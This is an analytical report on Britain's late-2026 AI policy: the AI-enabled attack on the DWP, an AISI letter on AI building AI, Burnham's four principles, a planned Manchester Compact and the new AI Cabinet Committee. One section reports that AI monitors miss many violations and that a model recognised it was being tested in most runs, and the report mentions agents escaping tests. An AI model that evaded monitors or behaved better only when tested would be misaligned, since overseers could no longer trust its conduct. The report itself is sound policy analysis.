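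There is little public evidence that the attackers used AI. Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer he was more definite, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack." Downing Street was more cautious in its written statement that day, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it. Martin (2026) pointed out the difference in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. McFadden told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools.

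Burnham and Downing Street gave the same grounds for their statements. Great speed is consistent with AI, but hackers have used automated tools for decades, so speed alone does not show that AI was used. Martin reported that the government did not name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment. Burnham did not say whether people had used AI in the attack or an AI agent had carried it out itself. The security agencies may well have better evidence that they cannot publish, but the public evidence supports "probably" better than "confirmed".

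The DWP attack could plausibly have involved AI. Shortly before it, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and Burnham told MPs that there had been more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. The NCSC had also said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England warned about frontier AI models in the same week as the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

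The NCSC said that the attacks it was seeing did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get the basics right. David Knott, a former government chief technology officer, said that much of the government's infrastructure was outdated. Old systems may therefore have been part of the problem whatever tools the attackers used. Louis Mosley of Palantir, an American data company, put more weight on AI, arguing that models find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can catch them. Palantir has more than £600 million in contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and police forces, so it has a commercial interest in how the government responds.

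Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack and commissioned what Downing Street called "a rapid, cross-government review of all departments' cyber defences". Martin found it unclear how the investigation differed from the normal procedure after an attack on government. In January, under Starmer, the government had already admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed for years and that it could not meet a target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030. A separate plan for the wider economy had been delayed repeatedly, and officials now hoped to publish it on 9 December.

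The attack was the clearest practical argument that autumn for a cabinet committee on AI. McFadden, Nandy and Haigh were each responsible for part of the problem, and if the review found that every department had to replace old systems or change how it worked, none of them could make the others do so.

### Burnham's calls to the AI companies

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He planned to speak to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the following days. His office disclosed the calls two days later, but The Straits Times gave no details of what the men discussed.

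Burnham had good reason to approach them himself. Two of the three companies had reportedly been reluctant to let AISI test their latest models, and Amodei was a possible ally because he had recently outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But the calls still relied on the voluntary approach that Onwurah had questioned in September. Although the prime minister could ask for cooperation at a higher level than AISI could, he had no more power to require it.

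### AISI's letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November, the day before he appeared at the Liaison Committee. The government published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on Monday afternoon. Its main argument is that AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, which has brought recursive self-improvement "a lot closer in recent months".

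Much of the evidence for this comes from the companies. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, sets out the figures. For each day an OpenAI researcher works, AI agents now do an average of almost six eight-hour days of work under the researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of these several-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

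These numbers measure how much work the companies delegate, not how much they gain from it. Six days of an agent's work may be worth less than six days of a researcher's, and the Anthropic figure depends on what the company counts as leading a project. An estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, comes closer to measuring that gain. Using internal data, METR concluded that models are improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI has also rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it has given a model that rating.

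AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The strongest models released since then are improving even faster. With a doubling time of five months, AI can handle tasks more than five times as long after a year, compared with nearly three times as long at eight months.

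The letter also contains evidence that people are losing the ability to check what AI does. Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 logs of their activity, and people read roughly 50 of them, as ai-monitor reported. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on AI to supervise AI, though these figures don't measure how much misconduct goes unnoticed, because most of the flagged logs may be harmless.

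AI is not yet a dependable supervisor. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made the violations look justified. A company therefore could not fix the problem simply by giving its monitors more to read.

Safety tests are becoming less reliable too. In AISI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, so a good result is now weaker evidence of safety. Newer models also solve more complex problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves testers with less to inspect. July's incident showed that companies' own controls can also fail outside tests, since OpenAI learned of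 the attack only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

AISI may also see the most capable models late or not at all. Companies use these models internally for months, partly to develop newer ones, before government testers or the public get access, and they never release some of them. ai-monitor concludes that laws which apply only when a product goes on the market come too late. The same objection applies to AISI's arrangements, because a test just before release cannot show what a company did with the model in the preceding months.

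The directors told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will work for much more capable systems. In their overall conclusion, which Burnham read to MPs the next day, they said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain, that on the current course" AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with serious potential for harm. The conclusion describes what could happen if companies and governments carry on as they are, and AISI did not present it as a forecast.

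On 30 November the AI Security Institute (AISI) also published a longer explanation for general readers, the *Technical primer*. The primer says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. How far automation will go is uncertain, and there are reasons progress could slow as well as speed up. AISI is unlikely to have written both documents from scratch over a weekend, so it had probably begun work on the subject before the DWP attack. The attack may have made the announcement more urgent, but the government's concern about AI that builds AI seems to predate it.

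## What Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026

Burnham's first session with the Liaison Committee ran to 71 questions. The official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), lists 15 MPs as present, including Byrne and Onwurah. Hillier began by asking about the attack on the DWP. At the end of his first answer, Burnham told her that he had "something significant to say about AI" and asked whether this was the right moment. She first asked for his advice to benefit claimants, which was not to worry, and then let Byrne ask a quick follow-up.

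Byrne asked how Britain would improve its defences against AI-enabled attacks and deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. He said the urgent debate of the past month was about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham spent nearly all his answer on the second question. On cyber defence, he gave Byrne only the figure for November's rise in AI-assisted attacks. He had already told Hillier about the investigation into the DWP attack and the reviews he had ordered.

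The statement was clearly prepared. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before making it, and asked MPs to treat the day as the start of a new conversation about AI. He read out two passages from AISI's letter, including its caveat about being highly uncertain.

Burnham was less careful when he spoke for himself. According to the official release from the Prime Minister's Office, he thinks "we could be approaching" a point where AI development involves few or no people, but he also said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told MPs later in the hearing that "we're at the tipping point". AISI's letter supports only the first and most cautious of these statements.

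The letter gives a reason for acting before the evidence is complete. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its directors as saying clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

Burnham told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody. He said AI "needs to be preserved as a force for good", and he expected it to bring huge gains to society in the next decade, including in health research and productivity. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had made a more specific case on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), arguing that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if it spreads through the economy, and that this will not happen unless people trust it.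 The committee thought that recent incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests and got into government systems, had damaged that trust.

On that view, safety rules help growth. That is probably true in general, but the two can still conflict. For example, a new model might speed up medical research before anyone could show that it was safe to release. Burnham did not say which aim should take priority, and the AI Cabinet Committee, whose purpose includes both, may have to decide. He did not mention the committee in this first long answer to Byrne, although the release announced it the same afternoon.

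### The four principles

Burnham then set out four principles as a starting point for international agreement. Byrne published the spoken version in full that evening. It differs in places from the Prime Minister's Office release, which calls the principles "guardrails".

| Principle | What Burnham told MPs | Official release |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | There is control "at every level": AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene | The same, without "at every level" |
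| Transparency | Governments and the public know about the risks; developers share what they know and report incidents rapidly | The same in substance |
| Independent verification | Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks effectively, and might work inside the AI labs | Independent experts can check; no mention of working inside labs |
| AI as a force for good | Policy maximises the benefits while closing down the risks; developers concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" | The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept from bad actors |

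Human control would require a developer to build models that follow instructions, to notice when they don't, and to be able to stop them. Burnham did not define the "we" in "AI does what we want", and a company, its customers and a government may all want different things from the same model. Nor did he say whether the principle rules out all recursive self-improvement or only the unsupervised kind. Suppose a company let AI agents design and train its next model while one manager approved each stage. The manager would formally be in charge, but might be unable to tell whether something had gone wrong. The manager's approval would satisfy a loose reading of the principle, but a strict reading would require the company to stop until it could tell.

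The strict reading would be very demanding because, given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, no developer could honestly promise to keep a much more capable system under control. Governments would also need to ensure that ministers have the legal power to make a company pause.

Transparency is easier to turn into a rule, because a law can require a company to report an incident by a deadline. Burnham said only that reports should be rapid. He did not say what counts as an incident, who should receive the report, or whether the duty covers unreleased models that a company uses internally. The last point matters a lot, given how long companies use their strongest models internally. A reporting duty also works only if the company notices the problem, which OpenAI failed to do in July's attack on Hugging Face.

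The largest difference between the two versions concerns independent verification. Burnham told MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but the release left this out. Experts based in a lab could watch how a company trains and uses a model from the beginning, which AISI cannot do by testing it just before launch. Burnham did not commit to the idea, and its omission may mean that the government is still undecided, or just that someone shortened the text.

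Both versions leave open who would choose the embedded experts, pay them and decide what they may see. The experts would also need to be free to publish what they find, or at least to tell a government. Burnham did not say what should happen if they concluded that a company was managing its risks badly. Without some consequence, governments would learn about a danger through verification, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

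The fourth principle is more of an aim than a rule. In the spoken version, developers should control who gets their models. This would most affect companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have copied it. Burnham did not say whether he wanted to restrict open-weight releases, or who would decide which users are bad actors. The wording in the release is odd because few general-purpose models are "built for science and medicine", so a literal reading would exclude most of the products people use now. The phrase is probably best read as an example of good uses.

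### Whether AI companies will accept the principles

Byrne welcomed the principles and told Burnham that they echoed many of those in the report by his Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee had listed ten gaps in the protection against AI risks, including independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting, which Burnham's principles also cover. But the principles do not explicitly mention other items on the list, namely legal powers to get access to models, a power to stop dangerous activity, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. These are the parts of the list that would give a government or an injured person some power over a company.

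Byrne then asked whether the frontier labs were "actually going to roll with" the principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had sound reasons, such as protecting security details or trade secrets. But the example shows how a company could follow the third principle by letting independent experts in, then limit what the public learns from them, which the second principle is supposed to prevent.

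According to Byrne, Burnham replied that his comments were not "off-the-cuff" and drew on conversations with leading figures in the labs, including Anthropic. He said some people in the industry had told him that "intervention is needed", and that even they were becoming worried about the acceleration. He also cited AISI and other world leaders as sources of the initiative.

This is evidence that some companies want governments to act, but not that they accept these four principles. The Prime Minister's Office did not announce any new commitments by companies. In his calls that Saturday, Burnham had asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. According to the release, he has also asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible", and is offering them AISI's help with independent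 evaluation of their models. Companies could already get this help, and two had reportedly become reluctant to use it.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact is named after the city hosting the leaders' meeting, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) calls the "2027 Manchester G20 summit". ABC News reported that the aim is for G20 leaders to sign it there in November 2027.

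The plan goes back to Burnham's speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil. He was more modest in front of the Liaison Committee, saying that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that its role was to bring countries together. He told MPs that the King had also been convening work on AI and that a session at the palace would follow. On 4 December, ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the King and technology leaders had published their own principles, which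 probably came partly from this work.

The compact is still only an aim. The government has not published a draft or said whether countries would report on their progress or let anyone check it. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree, so a compact would bind governments politically at most. Each country would have to decide how to make its own companies comply.

American and Chinese companies lead the development of AI, so their governments matter most. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, thinks that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both countries. The United States looks harder to persuade. A few hours before Burnham's speech in September, President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".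 Burnham told MPs that "guardrails" was "President Trump's phrase", perhaps to make the idea sound less foreign to Washington. But when Trump used the word on social media that September, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The release quotes Burnham as saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but his plan depends on the agreement of China, a one-party state. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes the plan as an attempt to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable, and its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing". An agreement among willing countries would be easier to reach, but if it left out the United States or China, it would not cover many of the companies that Burnham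 is worried about.

The other difficulty is that the summit isn't until November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act, The Straits Times reported. If models keep improving at the pace AISI has measured, they will be far more capable by the time the leaders meet.

Burnham therefore has some earlier steps in mind. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that AISI will publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Britain's presidency covers 2027, so AISI has only a few weeks. The promised "details" could be anything from a full draft to a list of topics. Standards could supply much of what the principles lack, such as a definition of an incident or a test that a model must pass before a company uses it internally. Burnham has asked AI companies to work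 on them with AISI. The companies know their own systems best, but they also have an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

He is also opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Few governments have anything similar. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. AISI could teach other governments how to test models and interpret the results, which would help countries without a testing body judge what companies tell them. It could not give them access to the models, because it relies on the developers for its own access. The government has not said which countries will get help, or whether AISI would share results that companies gave it in confidence.

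### The cyber bill, the funding and the action plan

The government will seek international agreement on common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces dedicated British AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs have pressed for stronger oversight at home. The domestic measures in the release of 30 November therefore deal mostly with defending Britain against cyberattacks, the part of Byrne's question that Burnham had largely passed over.

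The main one is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face larger fines. These duties fall on organisations that might be attacked. The bill might make an AI company's data centre more secure, but nothing in this description would require the company to test its models or show them to AISI.

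The bill's new rules would not automatically cover the DWP either. The government plans an amendment committing it to review whether they should apply to government services. If the bill passed in that form, a water company would have to report a serious attack within a day, but whether the DWP, which pays the state pension, had to do the same would depend on the review. There are arguments for treating departments differently, since fining one only moves public money around. But a reporting deadline imposes little burden, and the government did not explain why it needed a review before accepting the deadline.

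In the release, the government also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. This money has a different purpose from the sovereign AI fund, which is also £500 million. The government did not say in the release how it would divide the money or over how many years. AISI could get most of it or very little, so the total is a poor guide to how much more frontier AI testing Britain will do.

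The last measure is the delayed National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December. The release includes a promise of "a generational upgrade to the country's cyber defences" for businesses and the public, but no targets or costs.

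## The prime minister's letter and the committee's remit and membership

The Prime Minister's Office mentioned the AI Cabinet Committee in only one sentence of its 30 November release. The three bullet points at the top and the passage quoting Burnham omit the committee and deal mainly with human control of AI and the G20. An article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* ("UK prime minister announces AI cabinet committee") (Zhang, 2026), featured the committee in its headline and opening but added no details beyond those in the British release.

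### Where the announcement first appeared

The earliest written mention of the committee is in the release, which went online at 15:14. Burnham had probably made his main statement on AI by then, since PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 14:58. The government published AISI's letter at 15:24, and at 15:49 Self reported that Burnham had "also announced" the committee. Burnham's letter to the Liaison Committee followed at 19:49.

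The sentence about the committee directly follows an account of what Burnham told MPs, which suggests that he announced it at the hearing. If he did, it was later in the session, because he did not mention it in his replies to Hillier's opening questions or when he set out the four principles. Neither the release nor Self quotes him on the committee.

### Burnham's letter to the Liaison Committee

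Burnham's letter is two pages long, and its official title gives its subject as AI. It is easy to confuse with the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent him the day before, which he read from at the hearing. Burnham's letter came out more than four and a half hours after the release, so the first reports of the committee cannot have been based on it. The wording of the committee's purpose and the news that Burnham would chair it come from the release.

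Prime ministers often write to the Liaison Committee after giving evidence, but they usually take longer. Keir Starmer appeared on 8 April 2025, and his letter arrived on 23 April. It dealt with questions from the session on subjects including child poverty, social care and Ukraine, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Prime Minister following his appearance before the Committee* (2025). His letter about the next session, on 21 July, is dated 12 August, and the Liaison Committee published it on 22 August as *Letter from the Prime Minister relating to his appearance before the Committee* (2025).

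Starmer's officials needed the time to collect answers from several departments. Burnham's letter covered one subject and was ready within hours, so his staff had probably drafted most of it before the hearing, as they had his statement. He may have to write again about anything he promised MPs on other subjects.

### What the stated purpose covers

According to the release, the AI Cabinet Committee exists "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". This is a press office's wording, and the formal terms of reference may differ. The remit of Starmer's Digital and Technology Committee, for example, named only its subject, digital transformation and technology, whereas the release gives the new committee two aims and doesn't narrow its subject beyond AI.

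The word "while" in the remit is ambiguous. It could mean that ministers should pursue an opportunity only if they can do so safely, or just that they should pursue opportunities and safety at the same time. Under the first reading, a minister could cite the remit to stop a hospital from using a model that AISI had not tested. Under the second, a minister could cite it only to ask for more care.

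"Managing it safely" is also an odd phrase, because private companies develop and run most AI, and the government manages only the systems it uses itself. Taken literally, the second aim would cover AI in a benefits office but not the training of a new model at OpenAI. Zhang's Chinese version avoids this by saying that the committee will manage the risks that come with AI's development. The Prime Minister's Office almost certainly meant this, as most of the release is about frontier AI companies.

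Giving both aims to one committee could provide the government with some leverage over developers before Parliament passes any law. Departments want to buy AI tools from some of the same companies that AISI wants to test. If separate groups of ministers handled purchasing and safety, a company could win a large government contract while keeping its latest model from AISI. A single committee could decide that departments will buy only from companies that cooperate with testing, as far as procurement law allows.

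The same arrangement could also weaken safety policy. Most departments stand to gain something from AI, such as investment, cheaper services or shorter queues, and these benefits are easier to count than a disaster that may never happen. A committee that dealt only with safety would at least have to discuss the risks at every meeting, whereas a joint committee also has to make time for data centres and hospital software. As chair, Burnham can make sure the risks get enough time, but only while he remains interested in them.

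The committee's stated purpose does not name any policy area. The committee could consider regulation, jobs, defence and public services, but some of these fit the wording better than others.

Regulation is a plausible subject for the committee. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that the government was examining "how our existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" to AI. He mentioned institutions as well as rules, so the work could include AISI's status and powers. But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, so the committee's first discussions of regulation may be about what Britain should ask of other countries.

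Job creation fits the committee's remit to make the most of AI, but job losses do not fit clearly under its remit to manage AI safely. In the release, Burnham says AI can help "create good jobs" and does not mention the jobs it might replace. If law firms stopped hiring trainees because AI could do their work, few people would call this a failure to manage AI safely, at least as AISI uses the word. Such job losses might still be the effect of AI that voters notice most. The committee could discuss them as part of making the most of AI, or leave them to the Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions.

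On defence, the release mentions only cyber defences, not the armed forces. A broad reading of "managing it safely" would include weapons that use AI to choose targets. Ministers may prefer to discuss such weapons in a smaller group that is used to handling secret intelligence, especially if the AI Cabinet Committee is large.

Public services fit most easily into the remit, because Burnham gives healthcare as his first example of what AI could transform. The meaning of "safely" is less clear here. The rights groups that wrote to Burnham in November were worried about automated systems treating people unfairly. An unfair refusal of benefits seriously harms the claimant, but it has little in common with the loss of control that Burnham described to MPs. The committee could take up both problems, but it would need quite different advice on each.

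### Who is likely to sit on it

The release names only Burnham as a member. The Cabinet Office's September list of cabinet committees predates the announcement. The best available comparison is the Digital and Technology Committee under Starmer, who chaired or co-chaired it. Its other members were the chancellor, the science secretary and Darren Jones, who sat on nearly every committee.

Burnham could not copy this membership exactly, because there is no longer a science secretary. The table lists the ministers who now hold the nearest equivalent posts. Their membership of the new committee is inferred from their responsibilities and from the makeup of Starmer's committee.

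| Minister | Reason to expect a seat |
|---|---|
| The chancellor | Sat on Starmer's committee; the Treasury has to agree to new spending |
| Louise Haigh, First Secretary of State | Runs the Cabinet Office and provides political leadership for the OPMC, which is responsible for AI strategy and AISI; the closest match to Jones |
| Jonathan Reynolds, business, innovation, science and trade secretary | Took over AI investment and science policy from the science secretary |
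| Lisa Nandy, culture secretary | Took over cyber security, online safety and the Government Digital Service |
| Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Works on AI full time and attends Cabinet |

The case for including the chancellor, Haigh and Reynolds is strong, because it would be hard to pay for a major AI policy, coordinate it or attract investment without them. Narayan is junior to the others in the table, but it would be strange to leave the AI minister off a committee on AI. Nandy's claim to a place is a little less certain, since her department's part in AI policy is mostly online security and digital services, but the attack on the DWP strengthened it.

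Several other ministers have a reason to sit on the committee. The foreign secretary will want a say in the Manchester Compact, and the home secretary in how the government deals with criminal use of AI. Pat McFadden's department has just suffered what the government believes was an AI-enabled attack, and it would also have to support people who lost their jobs to AI. The health, education and defence secretaries run services that could make much more use of AI.

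If Burnham included everyone mentioned in the last two paragraphs, the committee would have 12 members, three times as many as Starmer's. It would represent most of the departments that have to carry out its decisions, but it would be harder to arrange meetings and have a frank discussion. A group of five or six could work faster, but ministers outside it would have to carry out decisions they had no part in making, unless Burnham invited them when an item affected their departments.

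Membership will also affect the balance between the two aims. The chancellor and Reynolds are mainly responsible for growth. Haigh and Narayan oversee AISI but also work on expanding the use of AI in public services, and Narayan has a second post in Reynolds's department. None of the five works only on safety. Adding the home secretary would strengthen the focus on safety, though the Home Office has its own uses for AI in policing and at the border.

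### Vallance, AISI and the committee's staff

Lord Vallance's position is harder to predict, because chairing the AI Taskforce does not by itself make him a minister. Unless he also has a ministerial post, he could attend only as a guest or adviser. He will probably attend at least sometimes, since he reports directly to Burnham and has more experience of science in government than anyone in the table.

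The same applies to AISI's directors, who are officials. Their letter of 29 November showed that they can already reach the prime minister without a committee, and Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AISI was "a global asset", according to Byrne's transcript. The directors' regular attendance would matter more for the other ministers. If the directors briefed the whole committee, the chancellor could question them about a risk before deciding whether to fund a response. Otherwise the chancellor would hear about it from Burnham, Haigh or Narayan, who may not know the technical details or may have their own view.

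Burnham could invite a scientist, or even the head of an AI company, to speak on one item. But if outsiders became permanent members, the committee would look more like one of Starmer's mission boards, and its conclusions might not bind ministers in the same way.

The Prime Minister's Office did not say in the release whether the Cabinet Secretariat or the AI Taskforce would support the committee, including by drafting its papers. The Secretariat normally supports cabinet committees, but it is a team of generalists. The Taskforce has the specialists, and its most senior official is Ollie Ilott. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment as director general. If the Taskforce drafted the papers, ministers would get better technical advice, but from a unit whose main job is to promote the use of AI.

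### Meetings, sub-committees and minutes

The release contains no date for a first meeting and describes Burnham's chairmanship in the future tense, so the committee may not have existed on the day he announced it. He has reason to start soon because ministers will presumably want to agree on Britain's position before AISI publishes details of the new international standards. They could do this by letter if they can't meet.

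The government did not assign any of the specific jobs in the release to the new committee, or say that any of them would report to it. The committee could still end up discussing the DWP's own review of the lessons from the attack, the wider review of cyber defences and AISI's work on standards, since their results will probably require several departments to act.

It is also unclear who will chair the committee when Burnham is away, which could be often during Britain's G20 presidency. As his most senior minister, Haigh is the natural choice. A deputy could keep the committee working, but other ministers might put off difficult decisions until Burnham returned.

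Burnham could later create sub-committees, perhaps one for AI security and another for growth. Safety would then have its own meetings, and the full committee would settle conflicts between the two. Adding sub-committees would also partly undo the cuts he made to the committee system in September.

The Cabinet Office will probably reveal the membership and terms of reference when it next updates its list, and an MP could try to get them sooner through a written question. Burnham is very unlikely to publish the AI Cabinet Committee's minutes, since Cabinet confidentiality protected even those of Starmer's mission boards, which were not cabinet committees. Dunton's *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* reports that when Hillier asked Starmer to publish the boards' minutes in the spring of 2025, he replied that he needed to "go away and have a think about that". He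 refused in his letter that April, citing the precedent for Cabinet papers, according to Beyond the Vote.

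## Where the committee fits among the government's AI bodies

The AI Cabinet Committee can tell departments what to do, whereas most of the other bodies that handle AI for the British government can only advise, test, fund or persuade. The National Security Council (NSC) also has this power. It is a cabinet committee on security, defence and foreign affairs that David Cameron set up in 2010 and that the prime minister normally chairs. The table shows the arrangement in early December 2026.

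| Body | What it does on AI | Whom it answers to | Can it bind departments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee | Takes collective decisions on AI | Burnham, its chair, answers to Parliament | Yes |
| National Security Council | Takes collective decisions on national security, which can involve AI | The prime minister answers to Parliament | Yes |
| AI Taskforce | Directs and implements AI strategy; leads AI adoption in the public sector | Romeo and Narayan; its chair, Vallance, reports to Burnham | No |
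| AISI | Tests frontier AI models and studies their risks | Ministers and senior officials in the OPMC | No |
| AI minister (Narayan) | Leads the Taskforce and speaks for the government on AI | Haigh in the Cabinet Office, Reynolds in BIST | No, but he can propose decisions to colleagues |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advises on cyber security and helps to handle attacks | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for which the foreign secretary is responsible | No |
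| Treasury | Controls spending; shares the AI Economics Institute with the OPMC | The chancellor, John Healey | Not by itself, but it can refuse the money |
| BIST | AI investment and infrastructure, science, screening of takeovers | Reynolds | Only itself |
| DCMS | Government Digital Service, online safety, cyber security policy, oversight of Ofcom | Nandy | Only itself |
| Sector regulators | Apply existing law to AI in their own fields | Parliament and the departments that sponsor them | Only where the law they enforce covers departments |

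The entries on AI strategy, the AI Taskforce and AISI are based on two official documents from July, the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* and the launch release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. AISI's website is less up to date, and its page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter of 29 November still had a footer describing AISI as part of DSIT, more than four months after Burnham broke up that department.

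Regulators can occasionally force a department to act when the Taskforce cannot. In December 2023, for example, the data protection regulator fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for exposing the email addresses of Afghans who were trying to leave after the Taliban takeover. But each regulator oversees only its own area. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that people would therefore be harmed and have no means of redress.

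The AI Cabinet Committee could fill part of this gap by agreeing a single policy with the ministers who sponsor the regulators, including Nandy, whose department now has sole oversight of Ofcom, the media and online safety regulator. But it couldn't tell Ofcom how to decide a case, and the new regulator that the MPs and peers wanted would need an Act of Parliament.

Narayan is the AI minister, but the extent of his role is unclear. In July, Ball questioned how much AI work he would oversee from day to day. Ball cited Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, who noted that the Incubator for AI was moving to DCMS. Narayan has no post there, so he would not be in charge of this team, which builds AI tools for the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more hopeful, and welcomed both his promotion and his staying in the job.

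### What the committee can do that the Taskforce cannot

The July release said that the Taskforce would learn from an "empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The release did not give the Taskforce any power over other departments.

Suppose the Taskforce wanted every department to share data for an AI assistant for civil servants, and the Home Office refused because its records include asylum claims. The Taskforce could offer technical help or stronger safeguards. If that failed, Vallance could ask Burnham to press the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood. Prime ministers often succeed this way, but a private agreement with one minister does not commit the others, so the Taskforce might have to repeat the argument with the next department.

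The AI Cabinet Committee could settle the matter for everyone at once. Mahmood would put her case, other ministers with similar worries could support her, and Burnham would sum up. If she lost, the Home Office and every other department the decision covered would have to share their data. But she might win an exemption for asylum records, which the Taskforce would have to accept.

A cabinet committee cannot authorise a department to break data protection law, and it has no legal powers of its own, because Parliament usually gives powers to individual ministers. For example, the Investment Security Unit, which Burnham moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST in July, examines takeovers that might threaten national security, including takeovers of AI companies. Reynolds's colleagues could discuss the general policy in the AI Cabinet Committee, but the minister with the legal power has to decide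 each case on the evidence.

The Taskforce may be able to do much of its work without the committee. Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service had considerable early success because it could use the Cabinet Office's authority to "strong-arm" reluctant departments. The Taskforce can now draw on the same authority. The Government Digital Service left the Cabinet Office in 2024 and is now in DCMS, which Ball describes as a department with little political clout. Nandy may therefore find the committee more useful than Narayan does.

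### Overlap with the Taskforce

The July release puts the Taskforce in charge of "the direction and implementation" of AI strategy. If "direction" includes setting the strategy, the Taskforce and the AI Cabinet Committee have much the same job.

The obvious solution is for the Taskforce to draft the strategy, the committee to approve or change it, and the Taskforce to help departments carry it out. A Cabinet Office unit supported Johnson's National Science and Technology Council in a similar way. But the government has not confirmed that this is the plan. The July documents predate the committee's announcement by four months, and the Prime Minister's Office did not mention the Taskforce in its 30 November release.

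The general rules on collective agreement resolve part of the overlap. Whatever the Taskforce's remit, a significant policy that affects several departments needs their ministers' agreement, so the Taskforce could not impose a new AI strategy on them. It could presumably still decide how to carry out a strategy that ministers had agreed. It would sometimes be unclear whether a decision was implementation or new policy, for example if ministers agreed that departments should "adopt AI quickly" and the Taskforce told them all to buy the same product.

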